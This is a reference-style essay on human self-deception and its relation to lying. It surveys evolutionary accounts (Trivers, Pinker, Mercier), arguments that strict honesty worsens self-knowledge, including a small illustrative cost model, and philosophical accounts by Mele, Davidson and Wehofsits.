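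In his commentary *Get thee to a laboratory* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning suggested that people could deceive others more easily by not caring about the truth. A seller who has never thought about the gearbox, and says whatever will sell the car, has no false belief to maintain and perhaps not much to be nervous about. The strategic view has to explain why people evolved to deceive themselves if this kind of indifference would have been enough. Its best answer is probably that buyers would punish such a seller if they found him out.

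### Whether false beliefs pay without an audience

Many psychologists have thought that self-deception helps people directly, by keeping them cheerful or getting them to try things. Trivers took this view seriously in 2000. He noted that people judge their options fairly rationally until they choose one, then become too optimistic about it, and he thought the optimism helped them follow through.

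Pinker argues that evolution did not need false beliefs for this purpose. For example, a venture might have a 35% chance of success and be worth trying at those odds. A person who acts only when he thinks his chances are above 50% would have to be deluded into thinking they were higher, perhaps 70%, before he would try it. But a person who acts whenever he thinks his chances are above 30% would try it with an accurate view of the odds. Both people do the same thing, and natural selection can act only on what they do.

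The deluded person is worse off in one respect, because he may use the false number again. Pinker compares him to a man who dresses too warmly and corrects this by adjusting his thermometer to read five degrees too high. He now dresses sensibly, but on a 30°F night the thermometer reads 35°F, and he leaves his potted plants outside to freeze. He should have changed his rule about when to put on a sweater instead.

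This argument doesn't count against self-deception that helps fool other people. The car buyer responds to whether the seller seems to believe what he says, and the seller can't seem more sincere by changing his own rule for when to act. Pinker therefore accepts Trivers's theory only where there is somebody else to fool.

Evolution doesn't always find the best design, so Pinker may be wrong about where optimism came from. He replies that if we excuse every bad design this way, we can explain anything. It seems right to hold evolutionary theories to that standard, but this doesn't show that nobody deceives himself for comfort. A frightened patient may ignore a lump because thinking about it is unbearable, regardless of why the ability to ignore things evolved.

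Trivers moved closer to Pinker's position. By the time of his 2011 book *The Folly of Fools*, he told Cook he believed self-deception had benefited people in the past by helping them deceive others. He mentioned that couples who wrongly remember their marriage as steadily improving are more likely to stay together, but warned that cause and effect are uncertain.

A two-year study of almost 1,000 Australian high school boys, described in Scientific American, compared the private and social benefits of overconfidence. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability or intelligence did not later have better mental health or perform better in sport or at school, but those who were overconfident about their athletic ability did become more popular. This is some evidence against the idea that people overrate themselves because it cheers or motivates them, but it supports the strategic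 view only weakly. Overconfidence about intelligence did not make boys more popular, and the researchers suggest that sport may have mattered more to them. Classmates may also have liked the boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability for something else that went along with confidence.

### Whether bias is a by-product of arguing

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, proposed in *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?* (2011) that the biases von Hippel and Trivers describe did not evolve to produce self-deception. He and Dan Sperber had argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Someone who wants to win an argument looks for reasons that support his own side. If he reasons the same way when alone, he will end up with beliefs more favourable to himself than the evidence warrants, even if those beliefs never helped anyone to deceive.

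Both theories trace the bias to the need to persuade, but they disagree about what makes someone persuasive. For Mercier, it is the one-sided reasons a person collects, which a barrister can use perfectly well while privately thinking his client guilty. For von Hippel and Trivers, the belief itself helps, so the barrister should do better if he is convinced of his client's innocence.

Mercier also argues that biased beliefs can make it harder to get a message across. The car seller who has never considered that his gearbox might be faulty will have no answer ready when it grinds during the test drive, whereas a deliberate liar would have prepared one. Von Hippel and Trivers concluded that none of the commentaries required a major change to their theory. But Mercier's explanation is simpler, because it needs only a habit of one-sided reasoning that continues in private. The strategic view's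 extra complexity is justified only if sincere believers prove more persuasive than people who know they are lying.

### One goal, two methods

Trivers's theory gives little support to Yudkowsky's idea of a circuit for lying in general, although Trivers called self-deception "lying to oneself" and compared biased information within a person to deception between people. In his theory, lying and self-deception have the same goal, getting someone else to believe something false, but use different methods. Self-deception is useful, on this view, because it spares a person the mental work and nervousness of lying. For example, a car seller who avoids learning about faults by not going to a mechanic needs none of the planning that faking a service history takes.

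The theory suggests that lying and self-deception should often replace each other. Once the seller believes his gearbox is sound, he has no need to lie about it, and on Wehofsits's view he is no longer fully deceiving the buyer either. A person might lie in some situations and deceive himself in others, depending on which was safer. If so, how often he lies would be a poor guide to how well he knows himself.

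Trivers opposed self-deception for a moral reason that Kant might have shared. He told Cook that he was against deception and that self-deception "only compounds the felony", since it means lying to two people instead of one. But he said that although he had rich insight into his own self-deception after the fact, he had hardly improved at preventing it. After at least forty years of petty theft, he still didn't notice himself stealing.

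When Trivers caught himself, it was usually because of something he could see or hear. He once took a corner too fast, and his one-year-old daughter fell over in the back seat. He began berating her nine-year-old sister for not bracing the baby, and only the harshness of his own voice made him realise that he was blaming a child for his driving. He noticed the thefts because his pockets were full. If the principal had asked him about the missing keys before he checked his pockets, Trivers would have said that he hadn't taken them, and he would have believed it.

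## The view that strict honesty toward others makes self-deception worse

A thief who has sworn never to lie takes a greater risk in noticing that he steals than one who is willing to lie about it, because he will have to confess if anyone asks. Defenders of the trade-off view think the same is true of much else that people would rather not admit. If people adjust their private beliefs to suit an audience, as Trivers thought, a rule against lying should make them do so more.

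### Lying on purpose to keep one's beliefs straight

Yudkowsky described an early version of the argument in his 2009 essay and rejected it. The man whose "Of course" he had been tempted to invent told him that a born nerd who wants to become more rational should allow himself to lie, and should practise when it is safe. On this theory, someone who may lie outright no longer needs to distort his own beliefs. The man thought people must lie either consciously or unconsciously, and that a rational person should do it consciously.

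This leaves out the option of telling the truth, so the advice makes sense only for people who will sometimes mislead others whatever they resolve to do. But Yudkowsky admits that he can't make himself speak only the truth, which suggests that there are many such people.

A safe occasion is presumably one where getting caught has few consequences. One reader of the essay said he had learned to embellish his anecdotes on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A clumsy embellishment under his own name would have made him a known liar, but nobody on the board really cared.

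Another reader, in a later discussion on LessWrong, illustrated the difference between conscious and unconscious lying with a man who is running late. He tells a friend he will arrive in ten minutes, when it will take him twenty. In the first version, he would have said twenty if someone had asked him privately with nothing at stake. In the second, he would still have said ten, because wishful thinking had kept him from counting the likely delays. The reader thought most people would call only the first a lie. A man who gives up lying therefore has to stop doing the first but can go on doing the second with a clear conscience. The friend waits just as long in both versions, but in the second the man has also deceived himself.

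### Errol's art

In *Know thyself vs. know one another*, Katja Grace asks her readers to imagine a friend who promises to tell anyone who asks whatever they have told him. They would probably not be very frank with him. Grace thinks that people who resolve to report their thoughts to others will be less frank with themselves for the same reason.

Her main example is about a friend called Errol, who makes art. Suppose you are wondering what you think of his pictures, and you have committed yourself to telling him the answer, whatever it is. You will be tempted to interpret whatever you feel when you look at them as liking them. You will then sincerely tell him that you like them, and both of you will be wrong about your opinion. If you had been prepared to lie to him, you could at least have found out what you thought.

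Grace states two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that people can't fully consciously control how deluded they are about their own minds. If they could, you could decide to face your opinion of the art and still keep your promise. The second is that the unconscious parts of the mind that do control this respond to incentives. If they didn't, the promise to Errol wouldn't affect what you believed. Grace says both seem true to her but offers no evidence.

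The second is more doubtful, though it doesn't require unconscious scheming. Benjamin Hoffman's *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) describes marketing that follows incentives without any intention to mislead. A company tests its advertisements until it finds the one that attracts the most customers, without asking why it works. It will probably end up making false claims, because the procedure doesn't favour true ones. A mind might similarly settle on a convenient reading of a picture. But the company learns from its sales figures, whereas your mind would have to anticipate an awkward conversation with Errol and adjust your experience in advance. Hoffman's example doesn't show that minds can do this.

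Grace also chose a subject that is easy to be mistaken about. A faint feeling of interest could be taken for liking a picture or for politeness. A bathroom scale would be much harder to misread, even with many people waiting to hear the number.

Her advice to lie in such cases is meant for people who want both themselves and others to have correct information. By that standard, her case is weaker than it looks. Suppose a promise of honesty leads you to face your real opinion with probability p. You and Errol then both know the truth with probability p, and otherwise neither of you does, so on average 2p people know it. If you lie to him, only you know it, so the promise does better whenever p is above one half. If three other friends also ask, the promise informs 5p people on average and does better whenever p is above one fifth.

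For someone who cares only about her own self-knowledge, lying is better at any p below 1, provided that permission to lie really frees her to find out what she thinks.

### The wish to look good

Grace writes about people who choose not to lie, while Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, emphasises that people have a limited ability to lie. For example, a man may want others to think he is an excellent driver. If he were a perfect liar, he could claim to be one while knowing that he is average. Since he can't lie perfectly, he may come to believe the claim. Christiano concludes that conscious beliefs don't seem to be mostly optimised to track reality.

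An honesty norm would affect the driver much as being a bad liar would, because both make it harder for him to say what he doesn't believe. Practice at lying would have the opposite effect.

Christiano thinks this view has significant implications for how people should reason and behave. One seems to be that feeling sure is weak evidence on any subject where a person wants to look good. For example, a driver judging his own skill should count his insurance claims rather than rely on how confident he feels.

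Christiano's own rule of conduct leaves little room for lying, though his view might also seem to imply that he should lie more, as the man in Yudkowsky's essay recommended. *Taking integrity literally* quotes him as saying that he chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, while pretending that choosing an action would cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he therefore counts the disadvantage of the other person having known that he would break it. Most lies look useless under this rule, because nobody would believe a lie they expected.

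Christiano's account of bias implies that someone who follows the rule should expect more pressure on his private beliefs. Applying the rule to what he does alone might also relieve that pressure. For example, deciding not to count one's insurance claims is an action, and few drivers would want others to know they had done it.

Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson describe a similar pressure on whole societies in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They write that people respond to norms against lying by working a little harder not to get caught, for example by cherry-picking the truth. They think politicians mostly repeat their own self-deceptions, which are much harder to catch and prosecute than lies.

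### A small model

A simple model can illustrate when a norm against lying would distort beliefs. Neither Grace nor Christiano proposed the model, which was made for this reference and uses invented numbers.

A woman's Spanish deserves a score of 50 out of 100. She believes that it deserves b, and she tells an employer that it deserves r. She faces two costs:

- A false belief costs her (k/2)(b − 50)², because she has to ignore evidence and may take on work she can't do.
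- A lie costs her (c/2)(r − b)², because she feels guilty or nervous and the employer may find out.

The numbers k and c determine how much each penalty matters to her. Because the model squares the gaps, doubling a gap quadruples its penalty. The model assumes that her belief and her claim settle wherever she does best overall, but she doesn't have to calculate this herself. It also assumes that a norm against lying raises c.

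Suppose first that she badly needs a job that requires a score of 70, so she must claim 70. Her total cost is lowest when raising her belief slightly would add as much to the cost of the false belief as it would save on the lie:

k(b − 50) = c(70 − b), so b = 50 + 20c/(c + k)

If k and c are both 1, she believes 60 and tells the employer 70, a lie of 10 points. If the norm raises c to 4, she believes 66 and still tells the employer 70, so her lie shrinks to 4 points. She has become more honest with the employer but less accurate about herself, as Grace would expect.

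Now suppose she works freelance and can claim any score, and gains 10 for each point she claims. She raises her claim until one more point would add 10 to the cost of lying, which happens at 10/c above her belief. A higher belief lets her claim more without telling a bigger lie, so her belief also rises, until one more point would add 10 to the cost of believing something false. That happens at 50 + 10/k, which doesn't depend on c. When the norm raises c from 1 to 4, her belief therefore stays at 60, and her claim falls from 70 to 62.5.

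A norm could also raise k. For example, her friends might blame her both for lying about her Spanish and for never having taken a Spanish test. The table shows what happens if k rises to 4 along with c.

| Situation | c | k | Belief | Claim | Size of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must claim 70, no norm | 1 | 1 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Must claim 70, norm against lying | 4 | 1 | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Must claim 70, norm also covers self-examination | 4 | 4 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
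| Gains 10 per point, no norm | 1 | 1 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Gains 10 per point, norm against lying | 4 | 1 | 60 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| Gains 10 per point, norm also covers self-examination | 4 | 4 | 52.5 | 55 | 2.5 |

Whether strict honesty makes a person less accurate about herself depends on how badly she needs to make a flattering claim. Under a norm against lying, she will come to believe part of what she would otherwise have lied about if she can't do without the claim, but if she can settle for a more modest one, she will make that instead and her beliefs about herself won't change.

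The result also depends on whether the honesty norm covers self-examination. If it does and she must claim 70, the norm only returns her belief to where it started and her lie to 10 points. The wider norm makes her both more honest and more accurate when she can choose her claim.

Yudkowsky would probably object that the model treats c and k as separate, because on his view k should rise whenever c does. The trade-off view holds only if k stays roughly the same when c rises.

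The economists Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker similarly model people who trade off the pleasure of expecting a good outcome against the better decisions that come from being objective. They predict that people will underestimate how long projects take, and that rewards for finishing quickly will make them more optimistic and worse at spreading out the work. In their theory, this optimism doesn't depend on having an audience, so a norm against lying would neither cause nor remove it.

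### Changing the norm or the reward

*On Intentionality*, an essay on LessWrong, shares Grace's worry but recommends blaming more people. It argues that excusing liars because they were unaware of their own dishonesty creates a strong incentive for doublethink, so unconscious lying should count as no less dishonest than conscious lying. In the model, this norm raises k.

Such a norm would be hard to enforce fairly. The woman's friends can ask whether she has taken a Spanish test, but they can't see whether she examined her feelings about Errol's pictures carefully enough. People sometimes reconsider when they hear that they may be biased, but they usually defend themselves when they are called liars. A rule about visible steps, such as taking the test, would probably do more good than a general charge of dishonesty.

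The other way to reduce the pressure is to make the flattering claim less valuable. In *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (2018), Christiano points out that people may report changes of mind too slowly to protect their credibility. For example, suppose an adviser says a project has an 80% chance of finishing on time, then learns that its main supplier has gone bankrupt. She now thinks the chance is 40%, but she announces 65% because a large drop would make her first estimate look foolish. On the trade-off view, if her firm only forbids her to misreport her beliefs, she will start to believe something closer to 65%. If the firm stops treating a change of mind as a sign of bad judgement, she has much less reason to distort either her report or her belief.

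### Silence and tact

People who refuse to lie can often stay silent or choose their words carefully. You could tell Errol that you like his use of blue, if you do, and keep the rest to yourself. If these options are available, a promise not to lie gives you little reason to misread your own opinion.

We can add silence to the model by letting the woman decide not to apply for the job. She then makes no claim, believes 50 and gives up the value of the job. Claiming 70 lowers her payoff by 100 in total without the norm against lying, and by 160 with it. If the job is worth 130, she applies without the norm and believes 60, but with the norm she doesn't apply and sees herself accurately. If the job is worth 200, she applies either way, and the norm moves her belief from 60 to 66. So the norm improves her self-knowledge when the job is moderately valuable to her, but harms it when the job is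 very valuable.

A defender of the trade-off view can reply that silence often reveals what a person thinks. Simler and Hanson retell a Chinese parable about a powerful man, Zhao Gao, who brought a deer to a meeting with the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor trusted him and agreed, as did many of the officials, but others objected or kept silent. Zhao Gao soon murdered every official who had refused to call the deer a horse. An official who had sworn never to lie could therefore survive only by really believing that the deer was a horse, while one who was willing to lie could survive without deceiving himself.

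Few friends are as dangerous as Zhao Gao, but Errol will notice if you praise everyone's pictures except his. You can avoid this by never commenting on friends' work, even when you love it. That protects your self-knowledge without a lie, but Errol learns nothing from you. *On Lies and Liars* describes someone who used silence this way. They argued that lies of omission are not lies, and planned to keep their most relevant opinions private. Grace also wanted other people to have correct information, and by that standard silence is no better than lying.

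Answering honestly with tact takes skill. *A Dissent on Honesty* describes a job applicant who loves widgets so much that interviewers who hear the truth think he is lying, insane or too weird to deal with. It raises the question of whether he has to keep answering honestly until he runs out of rent money and becomes homeless. One reply suggested he say that he enjoys designing widgets so much that others sometimes find it strange. That answer is honest and rather charming, but he has to think of it while the interviewer is waiting. Yudkowsky conceded that this is easier for people who are good with words. The trade-off view should therefore apply most to people who are bad at tact and face direct questions when honest answers could seriously harm them.

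### Permission and habit

Someone who allows herself to lie in hard cases may start lying in easy ones. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, who admitted to often deceiving themselves, said that manipulating other people could help keep up the comfortable untruths. This reader didn't trust themselves to lie even if it was useful, and thought that an expert in rationality could perhaps lie but a student should be scrupulously honest.

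On the trade-off view, a habit of lying isn't obviously bad for self-knowledge. Suppose practice makes lying easier for the woman who must claim 70, so that c falls from 1 to a quarter. Her belief falls from 60 to 54, which is closer to the truth, although her lie grows to 16 points. Her self-knowledge suffers only if practice also makes her care less about what is true, which lowers k. If k also falls to a quarter, her belief returns to 60, and if k falls further, it ends up further from the truth than when she began.

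The man who advised Yudkowsky could add that he recommended safe, deliberate practice, in which the liar knows exactly what he is doing. Another reader of the 2009 essay seemed to do something like this. With people he didn't consider sane and agreeable, he thought of himself as an actor in an improvised play "based on a true story". He said he had little difficulty keeping track, but admitted he might be deceiving himself about that.

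*On Intentionality* agrees that admitting to oneself that one is lying takes inner clarity, but holds that most people aren't capable of that much honesty. If so, the advice to lie consciously would suit people who already see themselves clearly, and they need it least. Others would tell the lie and then forget that it was one.

### Correction by other people

People who lie freely are also harder to correct, as Wilson's reading of Kant implies. A friend who hears the woman claim 70 can't tell whether she knows her grammar is poor, so may say nothing. Brian Tomasik's *Why Honesty Is a Good Policy* lists protection against overconfidence as a benefit of honesty, along with greater credibility and ability to make promises.

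A defender of the trade-off view can point out that a conscious liar already knows that what she is saying is false. The woman doesn't need a friend to tell her that 70 is too high if she has been free to find that out herself. People also don't always correct a sincere falsehood. Errol, for example, is unlikely to argue with someone who says she loves his pictures.

But she will also have faults she has never noticed, such as an accent that Spanish speakers find hard to follow. She can learn about these only from people who hear her real opinion of herself and are willing to dispute it. The trade-off view can allow for this if she lies to the employer but confides in someone who won't repeat what she says. Grace's example of the friend who repeats everything supports this arrangement, because people speak more freely to someone who can keep a secret. It works as long as the confidant believes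 her, and he may stop believing her once he hears what she told the employer.

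## The view that self-deception is not a kind of lying

Sam has long been sure that his wife, Sally, would not cheat on him, and he used to have good evidence for this. Recently she has been coming home late from work about two nights a week, and she often finds a reason to go out alone after dinner. A close friend has told Sam that she has been seen with a Mr. Jones at a theatre and a local lounge. Sam still believes she is faithful, but he is wrong.

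Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that philosophers have made self-deception needlessly puzzling by treating it as an inner version of one person deceiving another. In one of Mele's examples, Sam deceives himself into believing that his wife, Sally, is not having an affair with Jones. If Sam knew about the affair and told his mother that Sally was working late, he would be lying to her. But on Mele's account, Sam can deceive himself without ever having known about the affair.

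### Accounts that keep the comparison with lying

Intentionalists hold that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves. They avoid the paradoxes by separating the deceiver from the victim, either in time or within the mind.

It is easy to imagine a person deceiving their later self. The philosopher Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes someone who dreads a meeting a year away and writes the wrong date in his appointment book, counting on his memory being bad enough that he will forget the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more elaborate case in which an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and fakes diary entries that clear her. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten doing this and believes the diary.

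These people deceive themselves on purpose and without paradox. But Sam explains away his friend's report as soon as he hears it, rather than planting evidence and waiting for his memory to fail. Most everyday self-deception seems closer to Sam's case. Davidson himself did not count the appointment book as a pure case of self-deception, because the man's plan does not sustain his false belief once he holds it.

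For a purer case, Davidson imagines Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. He has failed it twice and his instructor has been discouraging, but he knows the examiner and trusts his own charm. He knows that the evidence as a whole points to failure. Because this thought is painful, he has a motive to make himself believe he will pass, so he dwells on the good signs and pushes the bad ones into the background. According to Davidson, Carlos has to remain aware of the unfavourable evidence, since this awareness keeps him working at the happier belief. He therefore believes both that he will fail and that he will pass, but never puts the two beliefs together. Davidson concludes that a boundary in Carlos's mind must keep them apart and also shut out his usual rule of believing whatever his evidence as a whole supports.

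Even so, Davidson, an influential defender of the view that self-deception is intentional, denied that Carlos literally lies to himself. He thought a liar must intend to present himself as believing something he does not believe, and must also intend to hide that first intention from his listener. To lie to himself, Carlos would have to do something with the intention of not recognising that very intention, and such an intention would defeat itself.

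In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre objected to one way of dividing the mind, Freud's idea of a censor that keeps unwelcome thoughts out of consciousness. The censor has to recognise the thoughts it keeps out, so it must know what they are. If Sam had such a censor, it would have to know about Jones in order to keep Sam from thinking about him. Either Sam has a second person in his head who lies to him, or the censor must hide its own knowledge from itself, which leaves self-deception unexplained.

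Some philosophers accept that the mind has parts that act. Lockie (2003), in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, argues that we cannot explain self-deception without an unconscious of roughly the kind Freud proposed, and that positing one removes the paradoxes. But if one part of Sam deceives another, it is unclear whether Sam deceives himself.

Davidson's boundary largely escapes Sartre's objection, because a boundary isn't an agent and doesn't have to know anything. But it also explains less. Davidson says that nobody discovers these boundaries by introspection, and that they are aids to describing irrational people coherently. They let us say without contradiction that Carlos has both beliefs, but they don't explain how he keeps them apart.

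### Bias without a plan

Mele drops both the contradictory beliefs and the intention. Philosophers call accounts like his deflationary. He lists four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive himself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person handles relevant evidence in a way that some motive has biased.
3. This biased handling causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
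4. The evidence he has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

People can also deceive themselves in keeping a belief that they once had good reason to hold, as Sam does. His belief is now false, and the late nights, the excuses and the friend's report together suggest an affair. Mele describes several ways in which Sam's wish for a faithful wife could bias how he handles this evidence:

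- He reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so Sally's public meetings with Jones are a sign of innocence.
- He asks Sally to explain her absences, or offers her an innocent explanation to agree with, and stops worrying when she does.
- His attention drifts to happier subjects whenever the question comes up.
- He sets out to investigate impartially, but finds obscure signs of her loyalty and misses obvious signs of the affair.

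Sam never has to believe that Sally is having an affair, and he never has to decide to fool himself.

Davidson would ask why Sam bothers to explain the evidence away if he hasn't recognised where it points. Mele replies that evidence can be threatening even to someone who hasn't concluded that it outweighs the rest. He also points out that many biases need no motive. People notice and remember vivid information more easily than dull information, and when they test an idea they tend to look for cases that confirm it. A wish can trigger these biases. Sam's wish makes his fond memories of Sally more vivid, and it leads him to ask whether she is faithful rather than whether she is having an affair, so he finds plenty of evidence that she is faithful.

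Mele draws on an experiment by Ziva Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine gives women a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while the difference between heavy and light consumers was much smaller among the men. When the article described only modest dangers, the difference among the women disappeared. The women with the most to fear probably read the article more critically or less carefully. We don't need to suppose that they were convinced at first and then set out to change their minds.

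Mele's later paper *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (2012) defends a qualified version of a theory on which people test ideas so as to avoid the mistakes that would hurt them most. For Sam, wrongly concluding that Sally is unfaithful would be worse than wrongly trusting her, so he needs strong evidence of an affair but only weak evidence that she is faithful. A jealous husband may care more about not being made a fool of, so he has the opposite standards and may become convinced of an affair on thin evidence, even though he would hate it to be true. The theory can therefore explain why people deceive themselves into painful beliefs, which a desire for comfort cannot easily explain.

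Intentionalists object that strong wishes bias people only some of the time. Mele discusses an academic called Don, who deceives himself into believing that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Before he submitted it, he had wanted just as strongly to believe that it was finished, yet he kept revising for another week. An intentionalist can say that Don decided to deceive himself on one occasion and not on the other. Mele answers that something must have caused Don to decide differently, and that the same cause could explain the difference without any decision. Perhaps Don strongly wanted to avoid submitting an article that wasn't ready, but had little to lose by misjudging the referees afterwards. This is a good reply, although it is easy to say what someone had to lose once we know how they behaved. Mele's theory would be more convincing if researchers first measured what people had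 to lose and then predicted which beliefs they would distort.

### Evidence that self-deceivers know the truth

Intentionalists would have a stronger case if experiments showed that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs at once. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tried to show this in 1984. They had people keep a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, twice. Before the second trial, they told some participants that tolerating the cold for longer was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that a shorter time was. Participants tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied it sincerely believed they had not tried, while unconsciously believing that they had.

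Mele accepts that these people deceived themselves but sees no need to assume they held the second belief. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She is wrong about her motive, and she need not know the real one at any level. The participants' wish for a healthy heart could similarly have changed how long they kept their arms in the water.

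Other critics point out that self-deceivers often seem uneasy. Sam might assure his friends that Sally is faithful and still treat her with suspicion at home. Mele thinks he could do both if he believed that she was faithful but also that he might well be wrong. In 2012, Mele offered two more conditions for readers who thought his original list counted too many cases as self-deception. The person consciously believes there is a significant chance that his belief is false, and he reached that belief by reflective reasoning that he wrongly considers sound. Mele does not think that all self-deceivers meet these conditions. Even someone who meets them only doubts his belief, while a liar normally needs to know the truth.

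### What follows for lying

On Mele's account, Sam can deceive himself without disbelieving what he says or intending to mislead anyone, as a liar does. But he must mishandle evidence, which a liar doesn't have to do. Sam could lie to his mother about his marriage while having an accurate view of it himself. He might lie to her and deceive himself because he wants to have a happy marriage and to be seen to have one, but he would be doing two different things.

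This counts heavily against the idea that self-deception is a lie told to oneself. It counts less against Yudkowsky's idea, because the quick improvements he noticed in his own speech don't require a plan either. A wish that makes a convenient detail vivid could lead a person both to believe it and to say it. But noticing that the detail is false and saying it anyway is a further step, which Sam never takes.

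*Self-Deception about Truthfulness* (Sleat, 2021) describes a British voter who cares about the truth but is wrong about himself. He is sure that he weighed the evidence impartially before voting to remain in the European Union in 2016. In fact he read newspapers that agreed with him, blocked friends who didn't, and never checked a claim. Sleat assumes for the sake of argument that the man is right about Europe, so his mistake is about how carefully he thinks. He tells no lies, but because he values truthfulness, he feels threatened when someone questions his, and so has a motive to keep overrating it. The example is invented, but it suggests that people who are proud of their honesty may have an extra reason to misjudge it.

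Mele's account also suits the strategic view better than the one Trivers preferred, in which the mind stores the truth unconsciously. The stored truth doesn't help a self-deceiver persuade anyone, and it might give him away by making him sweat. If self-deception evolved to fool other people, Mele argues, it would have worked better without a hidden true belief.

### Why a sincere believer does not deceive others

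Wehofsits shares this deflationary view of self-deception and asks how self-deception interacts with deceiving others. She argues that to deceive someone else, a person must be aware, at the time, that she is conveying something she thinks false or is not convinced of, and must consciously intend to deceive. Wehofsits then considers and rejects three interpretations of Kant's claim that inner dishonesty extends outward.

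People who have deceived themselves for long enough may go on to deceive others. Suppose Sam no longer has any doubts and tells a colleague that Sally is devoted to him. He believes what he says, so he is only passing on his own mistake. Wehofsits quotes George Costanza from the comedy *Seinfeld*, who advises a friend that it's not a lie if you believe it. She allows that Sam may still be partly to blame for misinforming his colleague. She compares him to a drunk driver, who is responsible for an accident because he earlier decided to drink.

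People may also start deceiving others once they have stopped deceiving themselves. For example, Sam finally admits to himself that his wife, Sally, is having an affair, but he wants his colleagues to think that he is happily married. His deception of others replaces his self-deception rather than extending it.

Most plausibly, Sam deceives others to keep deceiving himself. Wehofsits points out that people rely on others to confirm much of what they believe, especially about how kind or attractive they are. They want reassurance most when they have doubts, as self-deceivers often do. If Sam convinces his friends that his marriage is happy, they may tell him so and are less likely to ask awkward questions.

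Other people's agreement can reassure a self-deceiver only if she doesn't see through the reassurance. Wehofsits gives the example of someone who tries to persuade others that she is not envious. The more clearly she knows that she is envious and is misleading them, the less their agreement can comfort her. If she is hardly aware of this, their agreement may comfort her a great deal, but then she is hardly deceiving them.

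Wehofsits finds the same problem in the claim that self-deception helps people deceive others. As a liar comes to believe his own story, he becomes more convincing, but he also stops being a liar. She notes that von Hippel and Trivers use "interpersonal deception" both for conscious deception and for the sincere repetition of a falsehood, often without saying which they mean. The criticism of their wording is fair, but it does not refute their theory. A man selling a car with a faulty gearbox gets the same price whether we call his sincere assurances deception or error, and natural selection could favour whatever got him that price.

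### How lies can support a shaky belief

Wehofsits concludes that lying and self-deception can support each other if they happen at different times, with something like forgetting in between. Eleanor's case fits this pattern, and Sam's could too. He would have to admit Sally's affair to himself, tell his colleagues how devoted she is, forget that he had misled them, and later take their remarks about his luck as evidence that she is faithful.

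The same wish would drive Sam throughout. The weak point is that he would have to forget making up stories about his marriage, which is harder to imagine than Eleanor forgetting how she created a vague impression of being intellectual.

The sequence might not always need forgetting. Many self-deceivers are only fairly sure of what they believe, and Wehofsits's conditions cover people who convey something they are not convinced of. Suppose Sam thinks Sally is probably faithful but tells his friends he is certain. He deceives them about how sure he is. If they drop their own doubts because he sounds confident, their agreement may make him surer. He would have to overlook how much of their confidence came from him, but people can easily do that without forgetting a lie.

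A rule against lying would interfere with both processes, because Sam would have to tell his friends that he was worried. But even under a strict rule, he could find reassurance without lying. Wehofsits cites the philosopher Roy Dings, who distinguishes situating strategies, in which people surround themselves with those who already agree with them, from persuasive ones, in which they try to change what others think. Sam could use a situating strategy by avoiding the friend who told him about Jones. He could also persuade people by leaving things out, or mislead them without meaning to.

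People can also lie to others about one thing while deceiving themselves about another. Wehofsits cites Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, who discusses President Kennedy's lie about his secret deal with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. A politician in this position knows that his statement is false but may deceive himself about whether he is justified in making it, for example by thinking of it as a noble lie. Galeotti separates such cases from those in which self-deceivers mislead others only as a by-product, and from those in which leaders come to believe a false account of a political fiasco because they want to convince the public. The noble lie is the hardest of these cases to explain for anyone who thinks that conscious liars stay clear-headed, because the liar may remember the facts perfectly and still be mistaken about his own motives.

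### Arguments against separating the two

Real cases can be hard to classify as deceiving others or deceiving oneself. In Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, the relatives of a dying man, Nikolai, all wish that he would die quickly, but they hide this wish, keep bringing him medicines and look for new doctors. Tolstoy writes that they "deceived him and themselves and one another". The philosopher Amélie Oksenberg Rorty concluded that the line between deceiving others and deceiving oneself is arbitrary. She argued that people deceived by others usually take part in the deception, and that self-deceivers depend on others to play along.

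Wehofsits agrees about the mutual dependence but thinks Rorty goes too far. One of Nikolai's relatives might know that she wants it to be over, while another sincerely thinks that he is hoping for a cure. They may say the same words at the bedside, but only the first is lying. The distinction is not arbitrary, though it is hard to apply, because an observer may be unable to tell which relative is lying and either may change from one day to the next.

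Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, objects that Mele's account leaves the deception out of self-deception. If Sam merely misreads the evidence, he has made a mistake, which we don't usually call deception. Krstić proposes that behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead and it succeeds, whether or not anyone intends this. For example, some women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to widen their pupils because they wanted to look prettier. According to Krstić, wide pupils are attractive because they suggest sexual interest, so the women misled their admirers without knowing it. Sam may likewise know that blaming Sally's employer for her late nights makes him feel better, without knowing that it does so by misleading him.

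This definition covers both lying and self-deception but does not give them a common mechanism. It also covers a firefly that imitates the mating signal of another species and eats the males that respond, and a firefly probably has little in common with an embezzler apart from the result. Krstić also admits that the function of a behaviour is not always clear. A man who ignores signs that his wife doesn't love him might be misleading himself, or he might just be avoiding something painful.

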